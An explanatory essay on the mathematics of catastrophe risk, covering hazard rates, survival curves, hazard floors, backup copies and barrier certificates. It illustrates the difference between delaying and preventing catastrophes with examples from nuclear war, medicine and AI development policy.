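# Delaying a catastrophe or preventing it: when a safety measure can bring risk to zero

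## What is the difference between delaying a catastrophe and preventing it?

Delaying a catastrophe makes it happen later, while preventing it makes it less likely ever to happen, or rules it out. The two are easy to confuse in practice because a postponed catastrophe and a prevented one look the same until the postponed one arrives. Doctors face this problem when a drug might cure a patient or might only slow her disease. Writers on nuclear war have argued about it since the Cold War. More recently, it has come up in the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where many proposed safety measures work by gaining time.

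Researchers in this area use "catastrophe" to mean an irreversible event, which can happen at most once. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of how technological progress affects humanity's chances of survival, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Work on AI often uses a narrower definition. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) takes the catastrophe to be an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes the same event as "absorbing", a term from probability theory for a state that a system can enter but never leave. We can ask only whether and when such an event will happen, not how often, as we can with floods or recessions.

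### Hazard, survival and total risk

The mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review, traces the field back to John Graunt's 1662 life table. The field's central quantity is the hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. It is a rate, not a probability, as *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) stresses, so it has units such as "per year". A hazard rate of 1% a year does not make catastrophe certain after 100 years, because each year's 1% applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

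To get from the rate to a probability, cut the time up to t into many tiny intervals of length Δ. A world that has survived to the start of an interval survives the interval with a probability of about 1 − hΔ. The chance of surviving all of them is the product of these factors, and as the intervals shrink the product turns into an exponential:

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

The survival probability S(t), the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t, equals e^(−H(t)). H(t) is the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up from the start until t. The probability of a catastrophe by time t is therefore 1 − e^(−H(t)). In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 1% a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 after a year and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The two numbers are close when cumulative hazard is low, but the gap widens as it rises, and a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds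 to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Cumulative hazard can grow without limit, and the probability approaches 1 only as it does.

Total risk is the probability that the catastrophe ever happens. It equals 1 − e^(−H(∞)), where H(∞) is the cumulative hazard over all time. Residual risk at time t is the probability that the catastrophe happens after t, given that it has not happened by then. It equals 1 − e^(−(H(∞) − H(t))), because only the hazard still to come counts. If that remaining hazard is infinite, the residual risk is 1 at every date, even for a civilization that has already survived ten thousand years.

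A pure delay moves the catastrophe later without changing the total risk, while prevention lowers the total risk. Many real measures do some of both.

Medical statisticians have long had to separate the two effects. They use "cure models", in which some patients never suffer the event. Torrini, Amico and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models*, give such patients an infinite failure time, so the survival curve levels off at the share of cured patients instead of sinking to zero. They then sort patients by what would happen to them with and without the treatment. The treatment prevents the event for "protected" patients, who would suffer it only if untreated. It can at best delay the event for "always-uncured" patients, who suffer it either way. With data on thousands of patients, a statistician can estimate the size of each group. There is only one civilization,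 so any figure for its chance of permanent survival has to come from a model of the hazard.

### Three things that "zero risk" can mean

People who say that a risk "goes to zero" may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

Bringing risk to zero may mean that the hazard rate tends to zero, so that the chance of catastrophe in any single year eventually becomes as small as one likes. But small yearly risks add up, and if they shrink too slowly, catastrophe is still certain to happen eventually.

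They may mean that the residual risk, the probability of a catastrophe at any point in the remaining future, tends to zero as the world survives longer. This holds when the cumulative hazard over all time is finite, which is also the condition for having any chance of surviving forever. It is usually the claim worth defending, because it can be true even if there was danger in the past and there is more ahead, as long as the remaining danger eventually shrinks toward zero.

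Or they may mean that the total risk is zero, which requires the hazard to be zero at every moment, including now. This can rarely be shown, because it takes an argument that the catastrophe cannot happen by any route, and such arguments tend to have gaps. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, points out that even scrapping every nuclear weapon would leave people who know how to build new ones, and who would be under great pressure to do so once a war began.

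Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risk never reaches zero, but over unlimited time the yearly risks add up to only 2%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the residual risk is about 1 in 50,000. The hazard rate and the residual risk both tend to zero, while the total risk stays at about 2%, nearly all of it from the first few years.

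### Four hazard curves

A catastrophe can take a long time to arrive and still be certain to happen. Suppose a civilization faces a constant hazard rate of 1% a year. The mean wait for the catastrophe is 100 years, but the chance of surviving to year 500 is e^(−5), or 0.7%, and the total risk over all time is 1.

Now suppose a safety measure permanently halves the hazard rate, to 0.5% a year. The mean wait for the catastrophe doubles to 200 years, and the chance of reaching year 500 without one rises twelvefold, to 8%. This is a large improvement for anyone alive at the time, but the total risk that the catastrophe eventually happens is still 1.

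A different measure might hold the danger off completely for 50 years, after which the original risk of 1% a year begins. This moves the whole hazard curve 50 years to the right without changing the area under it, so the total risk stays the same. The same is true when the total risk is below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly point out that if a civilization faces a series of dangerous experiments, changing only their dates does not change the probability of catastrophe.

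In the final case, the hazard rate starts at 1% and falls by 2% a year, so each year's rate is 98% of the last. The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The probability of surviving for ever is therefore e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and the total risk is 0.39. The residual risk falls from 39% at the start to 17% after 50 years, 6.5% after 100 years and under 1% after 200 years.

| Hazard curve | Mean wait | Risk by year 50 | Risk by year 80 | Survival to year 500 | Total risk |
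|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1% a year | 100 years | 39% | 55% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Halved, 0.5% a year | 200 years | 22% | 33% | 8% | 100% |
| Postponed by 50 years, then 1% a year | 150 years | 0% | 26% | 1.1% | 100% |
| Fading, from 1%, by 2% a year | Infinite | 27% | 33% | 61% | 39% |

(The mean wait on the fading curve is infinite because in 61% of cases the catastrophe never comes.)

Hellman's best-known argument about nuclear war concerns the step from the constant curve to the halved one. A man who plays Russian roulette every day with a six-chambered revolver will eventually die of it. With 600 chambers, he can expect to survive a hundred times as long, but Hellman writes that his death is "merely delayed". Hellman puts a freeze on nuclear arsenals and a cut from 50,000 warheads to 25,000 in the same class.

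The argument is correct when the chance per trial is fixed. But *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (Hellman, 1985) claimed that it also holds when the probability varies with time, as long as the probability stays above zero. The fading curve is a counterexample, because its hazard rate is always above zero and the civilization still has a 61% chance of lasting forever. Hellman's conclusion needs a stronger premise, such as a hazard floor, which is a positive level below which the hazard rate never falls.

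His own remedy supports the same conclusion. He adds to his model a "world beyond war", a state that the world never leaves once it gets there. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of nuclear war and a 2% chance of crossing into that safe state. The total risk of war is then one in three, the chance that war comes first. In the revolver analogy, every pull of the trigger is independent of the last. Nye (2022), in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, objects that the likelihood of nuclear war depends on both independent and interdependent probabilities.

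### Risk per year and risk by a date

Most dashboards and policies report either the risk per year or the risk by some date, and neither is enough to work out the total risk. In the first year, the constant curve and the fading curve both have a hazard rate of 1%. Around year 35, the fading curve has fallen to 0.5%, the same as the halved curve. The risk by year 80 is 33% on both the halved and fading curves, though catastrophe is eventually certain on the halved curve and avoidable on the fading one. A forecast for year 50 is even more misleading. It ranks the postponed curve safest, the halved curve second and the fading curve third, although the fading curve is the only one of the four on which the civilization has any chance of lasting. Telling the curves apart requires an argument about how the hazard will change after the reporting date.

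Narod, Giannakeas and Sopik (2018), in *Time to death in breast cancer patients as an indicator of treatment response*, found the same problem in real mortality data. They simulated two imaginary drugs using the records of 45,647 American women with a common type of breast cancer, 72.4% of whom survived the disease for 20 years. One drug cured 30% of the women who would have died and did nothing for the rest. The other cured nobody but doubled each patient's time to death. Twenty-year survival was 79.8% with the curative drug and 79.9% with the delaying one, because the delaying drug pushed many deaths past the 20-year cutoff. At ten years the delaying drug looked better, with 90.3% survival against 87.5%.

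Measuring risk over a longer period helps only to a point. Hellman's *Rethinking National Security* converts a 1-in-500 yearly risk of a third world war into a risk of nearly 1 in 6 over the 80-year life of a child born today. That is a more honest number to give a parent, but it still leaves out the risk after those 80 years.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks attention should move in the opposite direction, from cumulative risk to risk per century. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that talk of cumulative risk makes enormous tasks look small. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of humanity lasting another billion years at a constant level of risk would require a risk per century below about two in a million, whereas many of the writers he criticizes put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. He also argues that people alive now can affect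 the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but can do little about the risk a million centuries away. Both points are fair, and they are good reasons not to credit a measure with saving the whole future because it made one century safer. But the per-century figure is not enough on its own. If later centuries have a hazard floor, no reduction confined to this century changes the total risk, and a reader cannot tell that from this century's figure alone.

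### Buying time with AI

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a per-period limit of this kind, under which regulators might require each company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that sat exactly at the limit would run a risk of about 11% in a year and 70% in ten. The total would be lower if the company stayed well below the limit or the dangerous period were short, but the rule guarantees neither. Gan's own estimates also cover a limited period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He assumes this period lasts 18 months if AI development runs at full speed, and works with a 75% chance of catastrophe in that case. He estimates that a policy that puts safety research first would lower the chance to 8%. Neither figure includes any risk that remains after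 that period.

Pausing AI development is the clearest example of a measure that may only delay a catastrophe. Some of the danger comes from each advance to a more capable system. That danger stops during a pause but returns when development resumes, and if nothing else has changed, the world faces the same risk later. A pure delay may still be worth having, even if the catastrophe is bound to happen eventually. For a pause to do more, something that happens during it has to lower the hazard afterwards. For permanent safety, the hazard has to keep falling, towards the lasting low risk that some writers call existential security.

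Safety research is the usual candidate for making a pause reduce the risk rather than only delay it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a year of safety research as cutting the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. That would lower a 75% risk to about 39%, leaving aside any danger during the pause itself. However, Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. If it removes almost none, the risk will still be about 75% when the pause ends.

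## What must be true of a risk for survival to be possible in the long run?

A civilization has some chance of surviving forever if and only if its cumulative hazard over all time is finite. This follows from the survival formula, S(t) = e^(−H(t)). A hazard rate is never negative, so the cumulative hazard H(t) can only rise or stay level. If H(t) grows without bound, S(t) approaches zero. If H(t) approaches a finite value H(∞), S(t) approaches e^(−H(∞)), which is above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner build their economic model on this condition, which they take to mean, roughly, that the world must be on track to grow ever safer.

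The word "roughly" is needed because the total hazard still to come must shrink to zero, but the hazard rate can keep spiking. Suppose the rate jumps to 1% a year for a year, later for half a year, then for a quarter of a year, and so on, with no danger in between. The rate keeps returning to 1%, but the cumulative hazard is only 2%.

The usual definition of a hazard rate requires the cumulative hazard to grow without bound, as Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things with long pasts tend to have long futures. If the cumulative hazard stayed bounded, the object would have a nonzero chance of lasting forever. *Is there a cap on longevity?* calls that chance the "cure fraction", as in medical cure models. An analyst who fits an ordinary survival curve to a danger therefore assumes, before looking at any data, that the catastrophe will eventually happen.

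### The condition year by year

Forecasters usually give risks for whole years. Let p_n be the probability that the catastrophe happens in year n, given that it has not happened before. The chance of surviving every year is the infinite product

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)…

This product is positive exactly when no p_n equals 1 and the sum of the p_n over infinitely many years is finite.

The sum has to be finite because the chance of surviving N years is at most e^(−(p_1 + … + p_N)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. This bound holds because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p).

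Now suppose the sum is finite. Then after some year, the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in those later years cannot exceed the sum of their risks, so a civilization that reaches that year has a better than even chance of lasting forever. Only finitely many years come before it, so if none of them brings certain catastrophe, the civilization has a positive chance of reaching it. It therefore has a positive chance of lasting forever.

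In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) calls a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if the chance of surviving forever is above zero. He measures the danger of the whole future in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's level of risk that would be equally dangerous. In one of his examples, each year's hazard is 60% of the previous year's, so the infinite future is only as dangerous as two and a half years like the first.

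Nye quotes a similar calculation for nuclear war by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of war is 1% this year, and each year's probability is 80% of the previous year's, the probability that war ever happens is about 5%.

A survivable sequence of hazards can still leave a very low chance of survival. Eubanks also considers hazards that fall in proportion to n^(−1−ε), where ε is a small positive number. These are summable however small ε is, but the years at risk come to at least 1/ε. With a first-year risk of 1%, the chance of surviving forever is about 36% when ε is 0.01 and about 1 in 23,000 when ε is 0.001.

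### Where independence comes in

This result is closely related to the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two classical theorems about infinite sequences of events. By the first lemma, if the events' probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. By the second, if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

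The right events to use in the lemmas are triggers, each of which would destroy the civilization if it were still standing. Events of the form "the catastrophe happens in year n" are unsuitable because the catastrophe can happen only once. Their probabilities, as judged from the start, therefore never add up to more than 1, even if the hazard is constant and the catastrophe certain. In Hellman's game of Russian roulette, the trigger event is a pull on a loaded chamber. The first such pull kills the player, but if the game could go on regardless, the loaded chamber would come up infinitely often, since the pulls are independent and equally risky.

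If the daily risks are not independent, they can add up to infinity without making death certain. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether the revolver is fully loaded or empty on every day. Before the toss, the chance of a loaded chamber on any given day is one half. These daily chances add up to infinity, but the player still has an even chance of surviving forever.

Dependence between years can also lower the chance of survival. If a coin toss decides which of two years will bring a disaster, each year's risk is one half and the risks add up to only 1, yet the disaster is certain. The first lemma still holds, since it doesn't require independence, but it guarantees only that disasters eventually stop, and one can happen before then.

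The product formula works in both cases without assuming independence, because each p_n is conditional on survival so far. For the player with the revolver, the risk is one half on the first day and zero on every later day, since anyone who survives the first pull is holding an empty gun. For the two-year disaster, the conditional risk is one half in the first year and 1 in the second.

Nye objects to the claim that nuclear war is inevitable by comparing international politics to loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962. That is a good reason to expect a lower p_n after a scare. But if the conditional risk stays above some fixed level above zero every year, war is eventually certain, whether or not the years are independent. To show that war is avoidable,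 Nye needs something like Garwin's assumption that the risk keeps falling fast enough.

### Why a falling hazard is not enough

For survival to be possible in the long run, the hazard rate must fall fast enough. Two hazard rates can both start at 1% a year and keep falling towards zero, but at different speeds. For example, after t years, the slower one could be 1/(100 + t) and the faster one 100/(100 + t)².

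The cumulative hazard on the slow curve is ln((100 + t)/100). A logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit. The survival probability is

S(t) = 100/(100 + t)

which goes to zero. On the fast curve, the cumulative hazard is t/(100 + t), which never exceeds 1. Survival levels off at e^(−1), or about 37%.

| Years from now | Slow: hazard per year | Slow: survival so far | Fast: hazard per year | Fast: survival so far | Fast: residual risk |
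|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% | 61% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 9% | 0.008% | 40% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001% | 37% | 1% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37% | 0 |

(The residual risk on the slow curve is 100% at every date.)

For the first century the two curves look much alike. On the slow curve, the chance of survival halves after 100 years, then after another 200, then after another 400, and it keeps halving forever at longer and longer intervals.

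On the slow curve, the catastrophe is certain, but the mean wait for it is infinite because a few extremely long waits pull the average up without limit. Ord notes the same oddity in survival curves of this shape. An infinite expected time to catastrophe is therefore not evidence that permanent survival is possible.

If a hazard rate falls in proportion to t^(−α), the cumulative hazard is finite when α is greater than 1 and infinite when α is 1 or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the possibility of surviving forever depends on this threshold. The danger from technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^k, and safety measures divide it by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If k is 1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

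Whether the cumulative hazard is finite depends only on the distant future, so removing all the danger from the next thousand years would not make an infinite total finite. It could still greatly improve the odds of survival if the total is already finite.

### Backup copies

Keeping spare copies of whatever has to survive is one way to make a hazard fall quickly. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculate how many copies are needed in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*. Suppose that each copy has a probability μ of being destroyed in each period, that the copies fail independently, and that any survivor can replace the lost ones before the next period. Then the chance of losing all N copies in the same period is μ^N.

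Keeping one spare can reduce the long-run risk of loss from certainty to 1%. If a single copy has a yearly risk of 1/100, then 1/101, then 1/102 and so on, its eventual loss is certain. Adding a second, independent copy squares each year's risk, which makes the chance of surviving forever exactly 0.99.

When μ is constant, no fixed number of copies N is enough, because μ^N is constant too. The number has to keep growing, but it can grow slowly. In an example from Eubanks, the owner of some data adds one hard drive a year. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever.

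Sandberg and Armstrong show that the number of copies needs to grow only logarithmically. If N(t) is the logarithm of t to base a, then μ^N(t) is a power of t, and its exponent is below −1 as long as a is less than 1/μ. If each copy has a 10% yearly risk of being lost and the base is 5, this schedule requires only eight copies after a million years. With a base above 10, the copies would multiply too slowly, and all of them would again be certain to be lost eventually.

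All this depends on the copies failing independently of one another, which is different from one year being independent of the next. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet, which could destroy every copy at once. If such an event has a constant yearly chance ε, the chance of surviving n years is at most (1 − ε)^n, however many copies there are. Sandberg and Armstrong call such dangers common-mode risks, and they expect them to matter more in practice than many separate failures that happen to coincide.

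### What a hazard floor does

A constant common-mode risk keeps the annual hazard rate at or above some floor ε. After t years, the cumulative hazard is at least εt, so the probability of survival is at most e^(−εt). For any positive ε, this bound goes to zero as t grows, so the total risk is 1.

Risk can reach a floor because progress stops. If the yearly improvements in Garwin's example end after 20 years, the yearly risk of war stays at about 0.012%. War is then certain eventually, with a mean wait of around 8,700 years from that point. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, permanent technological stagnation has the same effect, because it fixes the hazard at whatever positive level it has reached.

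The danger does not have to be present every year either. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between a third and a half. If a crisis only a hundredth as dangerous occurred once every thousand years, with no risk in between, the risks would still add up without limit.

The cumulative hazard from all causes is the sum of the cumulative hazards from each cause, so it is finite only if every one of them is finite. Ending the risk of nuclear war forever would not make permanent survival possible if the hazard from engineered pandemics never fell below some fixed level above zero.

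How much a floor on risk matters in practice depends on how high it is and how far ahead one looks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is below 1 in 870,000 a year. A constant risk at that upper limit would leave a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 years and a 32% chance of surviving a million. In Nye's account, advocates of nuclear abolition reckon that a 1% chance of war every 40 years adds up to a 99% chance over 8,000 years. At a constant rate, the chance over that period is about 87%, and it takes some 18,000 years to reach 99%.

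Survival for unlimited time may be impossible anyway. Sandberg and Armstrong observe that the universe may eventually be unable to sustain life, or even to store information. Somebody who cares about the next million years needs the cumulative risk over that period to stay small. A minimum annual risk of one in a trillion would hardly matter over a million years, but a minimum of one in a thousand would leave almost no chance of survival.

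### Residual risk either stays at 1 or fades away

Suppose someone knows the whole hazard curve, and the cumulative hazard up to any given date is finite. The residual risk, 1 − e^(−(H(∞) − H(t))), then falls into one of only two cases.

If H(∞) is infinite, subtracting the finite number H(t) leaves it infinite, so the residual risk is 1 at every date.

If H(∞) is finite, the difference between H(∞) and H(t) shrinks to zero as t grows, so the residual risk tends to zero too.

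If the residual risk, meaning the chance of a catastrophe still to come, is below 1 at even one date, it must eventually fade toward zero for a civilization that keeps surviving. A forecaster therefore cannot consistently hold that this chance will always be one in five. The residual risk can fade even in a very dangerous world. On the fast curve the total risk is 63%, but a civilization that survives the first 10,000 years has only about a 1% chance of catastrophe left.

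### When nobody knows the hazard

In reality nobody knows the hazard curve, and uncertainty about it can make a danger appear to fade when it is not fading at all. Suppose that the hazard rate is a constant, k, but that its value is unknown. A common way to describe such uncertainty is a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over the positive numbers. It has a shape a and a rate b, and its mean is a/b. Averaging the survival curve e^(−kt) over all the possible values of k gives

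S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a

and the average hazard among the survivors is a/(b + t). It falls roughly like 1/t, although the true hazard never changes.

With a = 1 and b = 100 years, the average hazard starts at 1% a year and the result is exactly the slow curve. Imagine 1,000 civilizations whose hazard rates follow this distribution. After 900 years about 100 of them are left, with an average hazard of 0.1% a year. The average fell because most of the civilizations with higher hazards were destroyed, not because any civilization became safer. Each has a constant positive hazard, so each will eventually be destroyed, and the total risk is 1.

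Economists and psychologists know this effect from research on patience. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) tried to explain why people in experiments discount future rewards as if the risk of losing them fell with the length of the delay. According to *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), he gave the unknown hazard an exponential distribution (a gamma distribution with a = 1), and the averaged survival curve was a hyperbola.

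Ord gets a similar result by assuming that k is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum. He compares it to Pierre-Simon Laplace's problem of an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. If every mix is equally likely at the start, and the first n draws (with each ball put back) are all white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). These chances shrink with every draw, but their sum is infinite, so a black ball is certain to come up eventually.

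Ord describes the fall in the hazard as evidential, not causal: "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." He shows that the averaged hazard can fall even when the true one is rising. Suppose the true hazard grows in proportion to time, as kt, and k is again equally likely to lie anywhere up to some maximum. In the long run the averaged hazard falls like 2/t, so a civilization in this position would lower its estimates of the danger while the true danger steadily rose.

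But if the observer is certain that k is above some positive level, the averaged survival curve eventually turns into an ordinary exponential, and the apparent hazard stops falling.

If there is some probability π that the hazard is exactly zero, the averaged survival curve becomes π + (1 − π)(b/(b + t))^a, which levels off at π instead of falling to zero. Suppose π is 20% and the hazard otherwise follows the gamma distribution above, with a mean of 1% a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 27%, and the chance of surviving forever is 20%. A civilization that has lasted 1,000 years can put the probability that its hazard was always zero at 73%, rising to 96% if it has lasted 10,000 years.

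However, survival alone cannot create this probability. Each safe year can only scale up the probability that zero hazard already had. If that probability starts at zero, as it does under the pure gamma distribution, it stays at zero after any number of safe years. The initial 20% has to come from some other argument about how the danger works.

The hazard can also be uncertain because it depends on future events, such as a war that could make the world more dangerous or a treaty that could make it safer. The same rule covers both kinds of uncertainty. For each possible course of the hazard, the chance of surviving forever is e^(−H(∞)), where H(∞) is the cumulative hazard over all time. The overall chance of survival is the average of these chances. Only courses with a finite cumulative hazard add to this average, so survival is possible exactly when there is a positive probability that the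 cumulative hazard is finite.

We can therefore conclude that catastrophe is inevitable only if we are certain that the world has a hazard floor. Someone who is 95% confident of this cannot conclude that the total risk is 1, because the other 5% may include futures in which the world survives.

Averaging the hazard rate before calculating survival gives the wrong answer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the hazard is a constant 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is zero. The average hazard is 0.9% a year, and putting that into the survival formula gives a 1.1% chance of lasting 500 years and no chance of lasting forever. The correct chances are 10.6% for 500 years and 10% for forever.

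### Four ways to meet the condition

A catastrophe is avoidable if at least one of these has a positive probability of happening, and if the danger up to that point is survivable:

- The exposure ends. In Hellman's words, the only way to survive pistol roulette is "to put down the gun". Somebody who pulls the trigger of a 600-chambered revolver once a day for a year and then stops has a 54% chance of surviving. The exposure has to end for good, since a danger that keeps coming back at the same strength has an infinite total.
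- The hazard decays fast enough. Garwin's 20% a year is easily fast enough, and a decline like 1/t is too slow. The improvement has to go on indefinitely, and it has to cover every source of danger.
- The system reaches a state that carries no hazard and never leaves it. Hellman's "world beyond war" is meant to be such a state. If the system could slip out again at some fixed rate and meet the old danger each time, the catastrophe would again be certain.
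- A rival ending comes first and removes the system from danger. A patient who dies of a stroke can no longer die of cancer. Such an ending is safe only with respect to the catastrophe in question. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's "probability of survival" counts only catastrophes of human making, so it includes futures in which a natural disaster wipes humanity out instead.

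## Can a system under endless random disturbance stay safe for ever?

A system under endless random disturbance can stay safe for ever, but in most cases only if it can reach a set of states that no possible disturbance can push it out of. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft and robots within limits, gives exact conditions for this. It also lets us derive the hazard curve, which we have so far assumed, from how the system moves.

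A control theorist describes a system by its state, which is a list of numbers such as position and speed. At each step, a fixed rule turns the current state and a random disturbance into the next state. Some states are safe, and entering any other state counts as failure. In a very simple case the state is a single number x, and each step halves x and adds a random push d:

x' = 0.5x + d

The system is safe as long as x stays between −1 and 1. The halving moves x back towards zero, and the pushes drive it away again.

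Safety over a finite horizon means staying in the safe region for the next H steps. Safety over an infinite horizon means never leaving it. A delivery drone needs only the finite kind, since each flight ends. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, explain that the infinite kind has only two possible outcomes. If the safe region contains a smaller region that the system never leaves, the chance of permanent safety is the chance of getting there before failing. If it contains no such region, the chance is zero. (This holds for bounded safe regions. A gambler whose fortune can grow without limit is an exception.)

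### Barrier certificates

Calculating the exact chance of failure is usually too hard, so engineers look for an upper limit on it. Their main tool is a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a danger score. The score must never be negative, and it must be at least 1 in every unsafe state. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, use two further numbers. The highest score at any permitted starting state is γ, and β is the most that the expected score can rise in one step. The chance of failing within H steps is then at most

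γ + βH

If the score is frozen at the moment of failure, the average score after H steps is at most γ + βH. Every failed run has a score of at least 1, so the share of runs that fail is also at most γ + βH. An engineer only has to check what one step does from each state, without simulating the system's whole future.

Suppose the pushes in the example follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1, and take x² as the danger score. The expected score after one step is 0.25x² + 0.01, so it rises by at most 0.01 per step. For a system that starts at zero, the upper limit this gives on the chance of failure is 10% after ten steps. After a hundred steps the limit reaches 100% and is useless, although the true chance of failure by then is below one in a thousand trillion.

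A better choice of B can greatly strengthen the guarantee. In an example from Laurenti and Lahijanian, a fourth-degree polynomial guarantees at least an 82.75% chance of staying safe for ten steps, while a cruder score guarantees nothing. For a model of a moving vehicle, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as the barrier and guaranteed 87% safety, while the standard polynomial method guaranteed 0% or failed to finish. A weak guarantee is therefore not evidence that a system is unsafe. To show that, an engineer needs an upper limit on the system's chance of staying safe. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions for such a limit over finite periods.

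The limit still grows with H whenever β is above zero, however good B is. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) proves a tighter limit for some barriers in continuous time, 1 − (1 − B(x₀))e^(−βT), where x₀ is the starting state and T is the length of the period. This has the same form as the risk from a constant hazard rate β and approaches 1 as T grows.

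If β is zero, the growth disappears and the expected score never rises, which makes the score a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the system ever fails is then at most its starting score, B(x₀). The score is like a player's money in a game whose odds are never in her favour. If she starts with 0.01 and quits on reaching 1, she cannot finish with more than 0.01 on average, so her chance of reaching 1 is at most 1%, however long she plays.

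The system can stay safe for ever in a variant of the example where the pushes shrink along with x. Suppose each step multiplies x by a normally distributed random factor with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected value of x² then halves at every step. If x starts at 0.1, the chance that it ever leaves the safe region is at most 1%. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) analyses systems of this type. The random factor has no maximum size, but the noise vanishes at x = 0, so the system can settle there. Santoyo and colleagues note that no supermartingale exists on a bounded region where the noise never vanishes.

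### Robust invariant sets

A robust invariant set is a set of states that a system never leaves once inside, whatever disturbance it can meet. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that a system has a positive chance of staying safe for ever from some starting state if and only if its safe region contains a robust invariant set. The proof assumes that the safe region is compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its own edge, and that the disturbances come from a known compact set.

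One direction is easy, since a system that starts inside such a set always stays safe. For the other direction, let V(x) be the chance that a system starting in state x stays safe for ever, and suppose V(x) is positive for some x.

1. Because the safe region is compact and the rule is continuous, V reaches a highest value, m, at one or more states. Call these the best states.
2. At a best state, V equals the average of V over all possible next states, with failure counting as zero. An average can equal the maximum only if practically every outcome equals the maximum. So from a best state, the system moves to another best state with probability 1.
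3. The same is true at the next step and every later one, so the system stays among the best states for ever. All of them are safe, so m must be 1.
4. Now suppose that some permitted disturbance could push the system out of the set of best states. Because the rule is continuous, all sufficiently similar disturbances would push it out too, and together they have a positive probability. This contradicts step 2, so no permitted disturbance can do it.

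So the highest chance of permanent safety across all starting states in the region is either 0 or 1. If no starting state has a chance of 1, failure is certain from all of them.

Tkachev and Abate had already proved a version of this with "probability 1" in place of "whatever disturbance". They also showed that when no such set exists, there is a fixed number of steps over which the chance of survival is below some fixed figure less than 1, wherever the system starts. The chance of survival therefore shrinks at least as fast as a geometric series, as it does under a hazard floor.

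A system that starts outside the invariant set can still have a good chance of staying safe for ever, if it can reach the set before it fails. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the invariant set fills 10% of the safe region, but their method guarantees some chance of permanent safety from about 87% of that region. From one starting point, that chance is at least 94%. An earlier finite-horizon method gives a guarantee that shrinks by 3% with every step and approaches zero beyond 100 steps.

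### Pushes of 0.40 and pushes of 0.51

In the system x' = 0.5x + d, suppose first that the disturbance d never exceeds 0.4 in either direction. From the edge of the safe region, x = 1, the next value is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The whole safe region is therefore a robust invariant set, and the total risk is exactly zero.

If pushes can reach 0.51, no invariant set exists. Repeated pushes of 0.51 drive x towards 1.02 from any starting point. Seven pushes in a row above 0.505 carry x past 1 from any starting point at or above zero, and seven below −0.505 carry it past −1 from any starting point at or below zero. Every stretch of seven steps therefore has at least some fixed, positive chance of failure, so failure is eventually certain.

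Failure may take an extremely long time. If all pushes between −0.51 and 0.51 are equally likely, the average wait is about 17 billion steps, or more than 500 years at one step a second.

| Largest possible push | Robust invariant set? | Average wait for failure | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
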